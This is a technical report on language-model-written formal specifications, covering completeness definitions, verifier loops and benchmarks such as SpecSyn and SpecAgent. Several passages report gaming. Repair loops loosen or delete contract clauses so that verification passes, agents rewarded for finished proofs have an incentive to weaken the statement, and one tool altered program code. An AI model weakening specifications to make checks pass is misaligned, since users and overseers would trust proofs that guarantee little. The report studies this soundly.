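# Formal specifications written by language models, and how to measure whether they are complete

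## What a formal specification is and what makes one complete

A formal specification is a machine-checkable statement of required behaviour, written in a language with exact meaning. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that an implementation meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that were run. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks with specifications and tests, that the cost of formal verification long confined it to safety-critical software. Language models are lowering that cost by writing the code, much of the proof and, increasingly, the specification.

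Lahiri (2024) wrote in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, "Formal verification is only as good as the specification it verifies." Once a program is proved to meet its specification, we have to trust the specification instead of the program. If the specification requires too little, a wrong program can meet it, and the proof will still be valid.

### Contracts, assertions and invariants

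Specifications of circuits and protocols often describe the order of events over time, as in "every request eventually gets an answer", and are written in temporal logic. The specification of a single function is usually a contract. It has a precondition, which the caller must ensure the input meets, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees.

The official Dafny tutorial introduces preconditions and postconditions with a method that takes two integers, x and y, and returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`. Given those names, a natural postcondition is `less < x < more`. The verifier rejects the program because this postcondition fails when y is zero or negative. Adding the precondition `0 < y` fixes this. Callers must then prove that y is positive, so the method body can assume it.

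An assertion is a condition that must hold at a particular point in a program. The tutorial uses assertions to show that a contract is too weak. Its method `Abs` computes the absolute value of x, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A second method calls `Abs(3)` and asserts that the result is at least zero, which Dafny can prove. It then asserts that the result is 3, and the proof fails, although the code does return 3. When Dafny checks a caller, it uses the contract of the called method and ignores the body, and this contract would also allow `Abs` to return 0 for every input. The proof succeeds after two clauses are added to the postcondition to specify the result, one for negative x and one for all other x. A loose contract is therefore harmful even when the code is correct, because people building on that code cannot prove some true things about it.

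Loops need a third kind of statement. A verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so the author supplies an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny proves that the invariant holds on arrival at the loop and that, if it holds before a pass through the body, it still holds afterward. Suppose a counter i starts at 0 and grows by 1 as long as i < n, where n is not negative. With the invariant 0 ≤ i, the verifier cannot show that i equals n at the end, because the failed loop condition gives only i ≥ n and the invariant does not rule out i > n. The invariant 0 ≤ i < n is too strong, since the last pass makes i equal to n. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n holds after every pass, and combined with i ≥ n it gives i = n. Loop invariants of this sort help with the proof but are not guarantees to callers, so whether a function's specification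 is complete depends mostly on its contract.

### Verifiers, and what a successful proof establishes

Four tools recur in work on language models. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus verifies code in Rust, a language for low-level systems software. Lean is a general-purpose programming language in which people also write proofs as explicit steps for the machine to check. Frama-C is a collection of analysis tools for C. Its WP plug-in is designed to prove that programs meet specifications written in a language called ACSL.

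Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver for most of the proving. An SMT solver is a program that automatically checks logical formulas about things like numbers and arrays. When the solver fails to find a proof, the code may not match the specification, or the proof may just be too hard for the solver. A successful proof is much less ambiguous, but it still depends on the tools being correct, and Verus's developers do not aim to verify Verus itself or the Rust compiler.

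The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation for what the verifier has proved in 1969. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, consists of a precondition P, a program C and a postcondition Q. It holds if, for every input that satisfies P, running C gives an output that satisfies Q. Definitions differ on whether C must terminate. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for grading model-written Verus contracts, counts only the inputs on which C terminates. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write tighter Dafny contracts, also requires C to terminate. Preserving an invariant doesn't prove that a loop terminates, because a loop with an empty body preserves any invariant that held at the start and may run forever. Dafny therefore also requires a quantity that decreases with each pass and cannot decrease indefinitely.

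If P is never true or Q is always true, the triple holds for any program, and the specification is called vacuous.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Most faulty specifications are less blatant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier can prove that a real sorting program meets this specification. It will also accept a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because no two elements of an empty list are out of order.

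The specification is missing a link between output and input. It should require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements, each the same number of times, in some order. Requiring only that the two lists have equal length would let [0, 0, 0] pass as a sorted version of [3, 1, 2], and requiring only that the same values occur in both would let [1, 2, 3, 3] pass. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the permutation clause in a specification for a task that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. That specification has three clauses: the output is a permutation of the input, the other positions keep their values, and the chosen positions are in order. Without the first clause, a program given [5, 1, 3, 2] could return [0, 1, 3, 0] and still satisfy the specification.

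Such a contract describes only inputs and outputs, so a fast sorting algorithm and a slow one can both meet it.

### Specifications as sets of input-output pairs

Treating a behaviour as a pair (x, y), an input together with an output, makes "demands too little" precise. A specification accepts the pair if P(x) implies Q(x, y). Let S be the set of all pairs that the specification accepts, and let B be the set of pairs that count as correct. Huang and colleagues take B to be whatever the program actually does. Two properties then follow:

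- **Soundness** is B ⊆ S. The specification accepts every correct behaviour.
- **Completeness** is S ⊆ B. The specification accepts nothing else, so it rejects every incorrect behaviour.

For the input [3, 1, 2], a correct sorting program outputs [1, 2, 3]. A specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order accepts this output and is sound, but it is far from complete because it also accepts the empty list, [7], [7, 8] and infinitely many others. Adding the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input leaves only [1, 2, 3]. The specification becomes unsound if it also requires each element to be strictly greater than the one before, because it then accepts no output for [1, 2, 1], not even the correct answer [1, 1, 2].

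A precondition that excludes too much makes a specification less complete. Acceptance is an implication, so a pair whose input violates the precondition P is accepted whatever the output. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows a model-written contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition rules out characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition covers only lowercase input and requires only that the output be a capital letter, so a method that turned every "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepts this contract, and repairing it requires weakening the precondition and strengthening the postcondition.

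Ordinary verification proves that a specification is sound, but not that it is complete. The Hoare triple requires that for every x satisfying P, the pair (x, C(x)) satisfies Q, where C(x) is the program's output. If B is the set of the program's behaviours, this is the first inclusion, B ⊆ S. The proof concerns Q only at the outputs the program produces, while completeness is a claim about all the outputs it does not produce. One can also ask a prover to prove the second inclusion, S ⊆ B, separately.

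If a triple holds for some postcondition, it also holds for every weaker one, down to `ensures true`, which in Dafny requires nothing. Scoring a model by how often the verifier accepts its output therefore gives loose contracts full credit. Wang and colleagues warn that when people compare systems this way, the one that writes looser contracts can look better.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verus-SpecGym* that a specification that is too strong may cause a correct program to fail verification, while one that is too weak may let the verifier certify an incorrect program. The second error is harder to notice because verification succeeds, whereas a failed verification prompts someone to investigate.

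### Complete by whose standard?

All of this depends on what goes into B, and researchers use three different standards.

The first is the existing program. Huang and colleagues use it, and state that their two properties measure how tightly a specification describes the implementation and do not recover intent that is missing from the code. This standard is sensible for documenting code that already works, and it is easy to apply because running the program shows what belongs in B. But it counts the program's bugs as correct behavior. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading gives [1, 2, 3, 4] and another, which drops every repeated number, gives [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the user meant the second and a model programmed the first. A contract that describes the program exactly is then sound and complete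 relative to the program, but neither relative to what the user meant, because it accepts [1, 2, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 3, 4].

The program can also be too strict a standard for completeness. Lahiri's 2024 paper has a task that asks for the elements shared by two arrays. For one pair of inputs, both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are acceptable answers, but the implementation returns only one of them. A contract that leaves the order open is therefore complete for the task, even though it would count as incomplete when measured against that program. Wang and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that a specification is in practice more abstract than any implementation of it, and so admits more behaviours.

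The second standard is a reference specification, usually written by an expert. Ye and colleagues define both properties relative to one. A prover can compare two formal statements over all inputs at once, but the comparison is only as good as the reference, and references can be poor. If a reference for sorting lacks the permutation clause, a generated specification that also lacks it will match. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks with human-written specifications, and judged 80 of the references arguably wrong. For 13 more tasks, the plain-language description allowed a valid reading that differed from the reference. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

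The third standard is what the user wanted. It matters most in the end, and it is the only one that nobody can give to a machine. Lahiri argues in the 2026 paper that the user is the only oracle, or independent source of right answers, for whether a specification is correct. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's specification by having the model write a second one in a differently structured language. The paper defines B as the set of behaviours the user intends and adds that only the user knows it. Every practical measure of completeness replaces B with a program, a reference, a set of tests or another model's reading of the request. A high score on any of these measures is evidence about what the user wanted only to the extent that the substitute reflects it accurately.

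### Two words with opposite meanings

Papers on this subject use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Huang and colleagues would call the sorting contract without its permutation clause sound but incomplete, whereas Wang and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues, would call it complete but unsound. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if it covers everything the program does. The other two groups treat accepting a behaviour as claiming that it is correct, so they call a specification sound if it accepts only correct behaviours.

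| Work | Accepts every correct behaviour | Rejects every incorrect behaviour | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | soundness | completeness | the existing program |
| Lahiri | correctness, or soundness | completeness | tests that stand in for the user |
| Misu and colleagues | correctness | completeness | runs of a reference implementation |
| Ye and colleagues | completeness | soundness | a reference specification |
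| Wang and colleagues | completeness | soundness | mainly a reference specification |
| Agarwal and colleagues | completeness | soundness | the informal problem, through tests |
| Dai and colleagues | completeness | soundness | the user's intention |

Swapping "sound" and "complete" does not always translate one paper's terms into another's, because two papers can use the words the same way for postconditions but differently for preconditions. Suppose a function deletes the element at index k of an array. The precondition should require k to be less than the array's size, but a model writes "less than the size minus one", which excludes the last element. Ye and colleagues call this precondition unsound, because the contract now accepts programs that mishandle the last element. Under Agarwal and colleagues' definition, the same precondition is incomplete, because it rejects a valid input.

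From here on, this report calls a specification "sound" if it accepts every correct behaviour and "complete" if it rejects every incorrect one, and restates results from papers that define the terms differently. Both words apply to the contract as a whole. A precondition on its own is "too strong" if it excludes valid inputs and "too weak" if it admits invalid ones.

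## Deciding what the specification must cover

Before anyone writes a specification, someone has to decide where its requirements come from, how many to state, and what counts as the program's behaviour. A language model told only to "verify this code" has to make all three decisions itself.

### Where the requirements come from

A plain-language request can be ambiguous, as Lahiri's example of removing duplicates showed, and a specification inferred from code inherits the code's bugs. Tests may also leave the intended behaviour undecided. For example, suppose a function should round a number to the nearest whole number, and its tests check only that 2.4 gives 2 and 2.6 gives 3. A rule that rounds 2.5 down and a rule that rounds it up both pass, so a model that generalises from these tests has no basis for choosing between them.

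For some jobs, the existing code is still the right source for the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presents rocq-dove, a tool for checking translations of programs from Rocq to Lean, both of which are languages for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. Given any Rocq source code, the tool generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, then grades a model's translation and proof against it. A faithful translation should reproduce any bugs in the original, so those bugs don't make the specification wrong. Theorem Labs argues that much feature work on large codebases also preserves the meaning of existing features, so the new specification can be derived from the old one. That is plausible for a rewrite that only makes code faster, but less so for a feature meant to change what the program does.

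A published standard is independent of the code, so it can expose the code's mistakes, but most application code has no such standard. Axiom, a company that verifies software in Lean, extracts a formal description from the production code and proves it equivalent to a reference that it writes in-house or takes from an authoritative source. The Ethereum Foundation describes proofs of this kind about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The reference was the official formal description of RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes.

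A model may also not use the source it was given. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude to specify Etcd's implementation of Raft. Etcd is a database that runs on several servers, and Raft is the protocol the servers use to agree on the order of updates. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. For another system, ZooKeeper, a model used a set to store the votes that servers receive. The set keeps outdated votes, whereas the real code overwrites them. Across leading models, the specifications scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

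Models can also choose useful properties, provided someone checks their choices. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have and tests them on many generated inputs. It found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas. A failed test could result from a bug in the package or from a property the agent should not have inferred, and the team validated the results extensively by hand before reporting them to developers.

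### Full behaviour or one kind of failure

A specification can describe everything a program should do, or only rule out one kind of failure. The operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, has a proof of the first kind, which shows that the code does what its specification requires for every input. Most software has many properties that a specification could cover. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Its author might want to prove that it never accesses memory it shouldn't, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that some thread always makes progress. The author must also decide whether memory allocation can fail and which operations happen in a single uninterruptible step.

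In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, targeted a single kind of failure across a large amount of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The proof goals came from fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the generated data to some of the library's functions. Anthropic restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the program compiled for RISC-V. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property was that for any input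 under 64 MB the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, its small proof-checking component, checked them against these properties.

Claude wrote the proofs but did not choose what to prove. The entry points came from existing fuzz tests, and the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that these tests were converted into specifications automatically. This conversion avoids the guesswork in the rounding example. A fuzz test applies the same check to every input, so extending it from the inputs the fuzzer tried to all inputs under 64 MB requires no new decision about what is correct.

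However, the specifications are very incomplete descriptions of what the libraries are for. A compression library that returned the wrong bytes without crashing would satisfy them, unless an assertion in the code caught the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses errors of this type, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If a rule is only implicit, there may also be no test or assertion to turn into a proof goal.

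The narrow property was still worth proving. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in the XML parser libexpat. If a library needed such a fix, the proof can cover only the fixed code.

The guarantee also covers only 239 entry points, and the libraries may have bugs elsewhere. EconoTimes notes that the analysis treats each program as a single-threaded, self-contained binary with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical description of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Problems with threads, code loaded at startup, and misbehaving hardware therefore remain possible. The proofs don't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop, because that is a different binary. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with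 the specifications it could not prove and some components that the proofs rely on, and has invited others to check them.

The project also included two attempts to verify a program's full behaviour. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. That proof depends on a correct formal description of CPython's behaviour. As a check, the new interpreter and CPython both ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs and agreed on 99.95% of them. OpenNET describes the remaining disagreements, roughly 850, as known edge cases.

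### Behaviour that the return value does not show

A contract can determine the return value completely and still leave out most of what a method does. For example, the contract for a method `Withdraw`, which takes money from a bank account, might require only that it return true exactly when the balance covers the amount, and false otherwise. A method that returns the right answer satisfies this contract even if it leaves the balance unchanged or empties the account. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), a tool that determines whether a Dafny contract permits more than one output, avoids this problem by counting the final contents of any memory the method may modify as part of its output.

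Suppose the author adds a clause requiring a successful withdrawal to reduce the balance by exactly the amount. Each call is now correct, but the contract doesn't stop a server from making two calls for one request, which can happen when a network delivers the same packet twice. Both calls would meet the contract, and the customer would pay twice.

IronFleet, a well-known verified system, had this gap. It includes a library, written and verified in Dafny, that runs copies of a service on several servers while clients see what looks like one server. The library's code recognised repeated requests and did not execute them again, but its specification did not require this. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) identified the omission. Silva and colleagues recount that after a small patch switched off the duplicate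 detection, the system still verified against the original specification. IronFleet comes with a simple counter built on this library, and with the patch, a duplicated request to add one could add two.

The released code did filter duplicates, so users would not have noticed the omission. Fonseca and colleagues list it as a bug that voids the exactly-once guarantee, but they record no crash or incorrect result from it. The omission becomes dangerous when somebody changes the code and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes, which is how people now hope to use models that rewrite software.

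Across the whole study, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. They found none in the verified protocols, despite searching for more than eight months. They acknowledge that three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the proofs worked and that bugs arose where the proofs relied on assumptions about the world outside the verified code.

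Repeated messages also caused errors in Chapar, which stores values under keys on several servers. Its verified algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the real servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In the researchers' test, a client set a key to "NA" and then to "Request". A duplicate of the first update arrived late at another server and changed the value back to "NA". A client reading from that server could then see another user's reply to the request but not the request itself.

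Specifications also often omit resource use. Resource limits are one of the study's three categories of shim-layer bugs, and a contract on outputs doesn't usually bound time or memory. A specification can also leave out the language's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, different from the Linux version, and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. An extract reproduced under the same title by jmason.ie (2026) reports that 105 million executions revealed no memory errors in the application code. Both bugs found by the fuzzing were outside what the proofs covered.

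### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

If models can write proofs with little effort, making the choices described above may become the main work of verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects easier proof writing to bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argues that models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. He accepts that the challenge will then be defining the specification, but considers writing one far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. Galois, in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, is also optimistic that verification can scale once AI automates proof, which the company regards as the most difficult and time-consuming part of the work. Theorem Labs goes further with rocq-dove, which also generates the specification.

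Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, are enthusiastic about using models to find bugs but think the bottleneck has already moved to specification and the choice of assumptions. In their account, seL4 took years of expert work on specification "before a single proof mattered". They also worry that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving.

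*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) discusses who examines the specification. When researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, readers could assume the proof was not trivial, because the researchers' reputations depended on it, reviewers had examined the work, and other people had built on it. Even then, the systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than people can examine in that way. He wants people to state which properties they have verified and what they had to trust, instead of calling software verified.

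The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kleppmann compares writing a specification with writing a proof by hand. The specification can take far less work than that and still be the largest task left once the proof is automatic. The two sides differ on how much software can be specified without much thought. The optimists have a good case for crashes, translations between languages and formats with a published standard, and the 123 libraries are strong evidence for it. The SysMoBench results are evidence against extending that case to systems whose intended behaviour someone has to work out from the code. Keles expects the difficulty to grow as software gets closer to its users. Mathematics can describe a database's job precisely, but a user interface depends on taste and on what people ask for, and he doubts that any single notion of correctness applies to it.

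## Having a model write contracts and invariants

Once someone has decided what to specify, a language model can draft the specification. The first draft often fails because its syntax is wrong, a clause does not hold for the code, or it lacks an invariant that the verifier needs. Systems that generate specifications therefore run the model in a loop with a verifier. Most of them start from finished code and describe what it does, including any bugs.

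### Generate, verify, repair

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, divide the loop into guessing, verifying and refining. In more detail, it runs like this:

1. The prompt gives the model the program, instructions about the specification language and, in many systems, a few solved examples.
2. The model returns a candidate, which consists of preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants placed at the right points in the code.
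3. The verifier tries to prove the code against the candidate and reports what it could not prove.
4. If something failed, the system repairs the candidate and goes back to step 3. It stops when every proof succeeds or the permitted attempts run out.

A repair can delete the failed clauses or send them back to the model with the error messages and ask for a new version. Chen and colleagues tried both on 49 C programs. Averaged over five models, deletion got 31.8 programs through the verifier and rewriting got 37.4, but rewriting took more than twice as long. Some systems also produce several versions of a failed clause and need a rule for choosing which to try next.

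Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, use a small example, a function that finds the first position of a value in an array and returns −1 if the value is absent. Here is a version of it with a candidate contract and invariants in ACSL:

```c
/*@ requires len >= 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. len-1));
    ensures \result >= 0 ==> a[\result] == v;
    ensures \result >= 0 ==> (\forall integer j; 0 <= j < \result ==> a[j] != v);
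    ensures \result == -1 ==> (\forall integer j; 0 <= j < len ==> a[j] != v);
*/
int find_first(const int *a, int len, int v) {
  int i = 0, res = -1;
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= len && -1 <= res < i;
      loop invariant res >= 0 ==> a[res] == v;
      loop invariant res >= 0 ==> (\forall integer j; 0 <= j < res ==> a[j] != v);
      loop invariant res == -1 ==> (\forall integer j; 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != v);
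      loop assigns i, res;
  */
  while (i < len) {
    if (res == -1 && a[i] == v) res = i;
    i++;
  }
  return res;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array's elements are readable. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, and the arrow `==>` means "implies". If the result is a position, that position holds `v` and no earlier one does. If the result is −1, `v` occurs nowhere in the array. The invariants make the same claims about the part of the array that the loop has already searched, so they imply the postconditions when `i` reaches `len`.

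In an example from Wang and Sun, a candidate lacks the invariant that no position before `res` holds v. Frama-C proves 21 of the 22 required facts but fails on the postcondition that the result is the first match. Adding the invariant repairs the candidate. The structure of the code also affects how much Frama-C can prove. Another version does the same search with pointer arithmetic and returns from inside the loop, and Frama-C proves only 10 of its 19 facts before running out of time.

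Their system, VeriGen-C, therefore writes the code and the specification together, in a style that suits the verifier. On HumanEval-X, a set of programming tasks, 44.5% of VeriGen-C's solutions passed both verification and a check against the request, compared with 5.5% for a baseline that had one attempt.

### What successive systems added

*SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a conversation with a model and mechanical editing. It gives GPT-3.5 four solved examples and a Java program, then allows ten rounds of correction. Each round gives the model one error from the verifier, with written advice if the error is common. If the candidate specification still fails, SpecGen swaps operators in the failed clauses: `<` for `<=`, plus for minus, "for all" for "there exists". It generates every combination of these swaps and tries the least altered versions first, preferring changed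 comparisons because they are most likely to pass. When the verifier refutes one version of a clause, SpecGen tries the next.

SpecGen produced specifications that verified for 279 of 385 programs. AutoSpec, which has the model annotate a program one component at a time, succeeded on 247, conversation alone on 218, and Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates, on 98. Without swapping comparison operators, SpecGen's total fell to 223, so GPT-3.5 was apparently often one operator away from a correct clause.

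Those programs were short, about 20 lines on average. The same research group later built *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for longer ones. It splits a C program into pieces and handles each function after the functions it calls, keeping functions that call each other in the same piece. For each piece, the model first writes a plain-language sketch of the specification. To strengthen the specification once its clauses verify, SpecSyn makes copies of the code with altered behaviour and runs the verifier on each copy with the same specification. If fewer than three quarters of the copies fail verification, SpecSyn shows the model one that passed, and the model has to propose a clause that distinguishes it from the original.

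To test this, the group collected 50 C programs, averaging 456 lines, with reference specifications written mostly by three doctoral students. They measured precision, the share of generated clauses that the verifier accepts as correct, and recall, the share of reference clauses that the generated ones match in strength. With GPT-5, SpecSyn reached 96.7% precision and 75.9% recall, compared with 87.9% and 68.1% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Recall fell to 60.2% without the splitting and to 63.3% without the strengthening step. The verifier proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties with SpecSyn's specifications and 883 with Codex's. SpecSyn needed nearly two hours and 350 verifier runs per file.

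*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) keeps SpecGen's conversation but changes which models are used. It sorts Java programs by their branches and loops, and picks a pair of models for each type. A small, cheap model goes first. If it fails, a stronger model starts a new conversation from the last candidate specification and its errors. AutoReSpec verified 67 of 72 programs, against 58 for SpecGen, at a slightly lower cost. The two systems' specifications did not differ statistically significantly in how many faulty programs they rejected, so it is unclear whether AutoReSpec's were stronger.

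SpecSyn usually treats a function's contract as final once it has verified. If that contract is true but too loose, as in the `Abs` example, the proof of a caller fails, and editing the caller's specification cannot fix it. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with four agents. The first plans which functions and loops need specifications and in what order. The second writes them, given up to three similar examples from an ACSL tutorial. The third diagnoses failed proofs and can go back to strengthen the contract of a called function, and the fourth criticises specifications that have verified. The agents may edit only the annotations. SpecGen, by contrast, has the model reproduce the whole file, and in the paper's tests it altered the code of two projects, which invalidated the results there.

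On the same 50 programs, SpecAgent reached 89.0% recall with the model DeepSeek-V4. The best result for Codex was 82.4%, with either DeepSeek-V4 or the newer GPT-5.6. SpecAgent's specifications supported proofs of 604 out of 811 targets, compared with 523 for Codex. SpecAgent took 28 minutes per program, while SpecSyn took almost three hours. However, by the tenth and last agent call, only 60–64% of SpecAgent's runs had a specification that the verifier accepted in full.

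It is hard to tell how much of this progress comes from the systems' designs. SpecSyn has higher recall than SpecGen with GPT-5 (75.9% to 60.2%) but lower recall with DeepSeek-V4 (61.6% to 74.5%). Each team also tested its own system. A general coding agent that can run the verifier comes fairly close to the best specialised system, so detailed pipelines may matter less as models improve.

### Why the loop favours weak specifications

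A function that returned −2 for every input would satisfy all three postconditions in the contract for `find_first`, because two of them apply only to results of zero or more and the third applies only to −1. The version that Wang and Sun present as successful, with all 24 facts proved, has these same postconditions. Adding `-1 <= \result < len` would rule out results below −1, but nothing in the loop would prompt a model to add it, because no proof fails without it.

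Repair can also open gaps that the first draft did not have. When a postcondition fails, the model may need to find a missing invariant, which is difficult. Deleting or loosening the postcondition is easy, and the verifier accepts that too. SpecGen's selection procedure always terminates, partly because if the verifier refutes every version of every clause, the procedure ends with an empty set, which leaves nothing to refute. Several of its swaps also weaken a clause, such as replacing "exactly when" with a one-way "if". Wang and Sun warn that repeated repair can gradually weaken specifications until they no longer capture the intended behaviour.

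Ayon and Ahmed's results fit this account. They measured completeness by counting how many mutants, copies of a program with a small deliberate fault, each verified specification rejected. With four examples and no feedback, Llama 3, a small open model, verified 57 of 120 programs, and its specifications rejected 42.3% of the mutants. With the verifier's errors fed back to it, it verified 103 programs, but the share of mutants rejected fell to 29.9%. For Phi 4, the number of verified programs rose from 57 to 85 while the share of mutants rejected fell from 73.0% to 63.2%. These averages cover only programs that verified, so some of the drop may come from harder programs entering the count. GPT-4o showed no such drop. With feedback, it verified 94 programs instead of 79, and the share of mutants rejected stayed between 84% and 85%.

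Without repair, Llama 3 verified 67 programs when given no examples, ten more than when given four, but the specifications it wrote without examples rejected only 10.7% of the mutants. Judged only by passes, the model would appear to do worse with examples.

Precision hides weakness in the same way. These are the scores that Ma and colleagues report for six systems on the 50 C programs, all using DeepSeek-V4:

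| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpecAgent | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| Codex | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| SpecGen | 95.2% | 74.5% |
| SpecSyn | 84.1% | 61.6% |
| Preguss | 93.1% | 28.2% |
| AutoSpec | 93.7% | 20.3% |

AutoSpec's clauses are nearly always correct, but they cover only a fifth of what the references require. Preguss's specifications are also incomplete, which is more understandable because it was designed to rule out runtime errors, not to describe full behaviour.

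SpecAgent addresses this with a quality gate, which runs only after the proofs succeed. The critic agent reads the program, the plan, the verified specification and the history of edits. It looks for missing postconditions, preconditions that exclude too much, and contracts that are trivially true. It can also have the verifier check whether two calls with the same input must return the same value, which would expose the −2 gap in `find_first`. The critic then returns one of three verdicts: ACCEPT ends the run, IMPROVE sends a local weakness back to the agent that writes specifications, and REPLAN restarts from the planning stage when a weakness involves several functions.

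Ma and colleagues added the stages one at a time. With DeepSeek-V4, the repair stage raised precision from 90.2% to 94.8% but lowered recall from 84.0% to 82.1%. Adding the gate raised recall to 89.0% and also improved precision. With GPT-5, repair increased recall by almost five points, and the gate added another six or seven. So repair does not always weaken a specification. Some of the gate's benefit may come from the extra attempts, which the team acknowledges in cautioning against reading these figures as independent effects.

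A more fundamental limit of the gate is that the critic compares the specification with the code and with a plan derived from that code, so any bug in the code becomes part of the standard. SpecRL instead uses training to discourage loose contracts.

### Why invariants are easier to judge than contracts

In `find_first`, deleting the invariant that no position before `res` holds v makes the proof of the corresponding postcondition fail. If the postcondition is deleted instead, every remaining proof succeeds and the invariant is no longer needed, but the contract now accepts a function that returns the last match instead of the first.

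An invariant is written to make a particular proof work, so attempting the proof tests whether the invariant is strong enough. A contract has no such test because it is the thing to be proved, and one that demands too little of the code is easier to prove.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that fills an array with ten zeros. A model wrote an invariant that implied only that the array had ten elements. The next step of the proof failed because it required all ten to be zero, and a stronger invariant fixed it. If the contract had required only ten elements, the weak invariant would have been enough and nobody would have noticed a problem.

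A proof fails when an invariant is too weak, but it can also fail for other reasons, so a failed proof does not always mean the invariant is too weak.

Callers partly test the contracts inside a program in this way. SpecAgent uses callers' failed proofs to find contracts to strengthen, and Chen and colleagues added calling code to their test programs so that loose contracts would be less likely to pass. But a caller tests only the parts of a contract it uses. A caller that checks whether `find_first` returned −1 doesn't need the clause about the first match. The outermost function, which a person or another system relies on, has no caller in the program. Incompleteness does the most damage in that function's contract, and a verifier doesn't warn about it there, just as it doesn't when somebody leaves out a temporal property of a circuit.

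### Where generation fails

Fan and colleagues studied 303 C functions and VeriFast, a verifier that requires far more annotation than Frama-C or Dafny usually do. VeriFast uses separation logic, which tracks which part of a program owns which piece of memory. This suits linked lists and other structures that a program builds and changes as it runs, but the author has to guide the verifier through each change of ownership. Appending one element to a linked list takes 16 lines of code, and the proof takes another 34 lines of supporting annotation.

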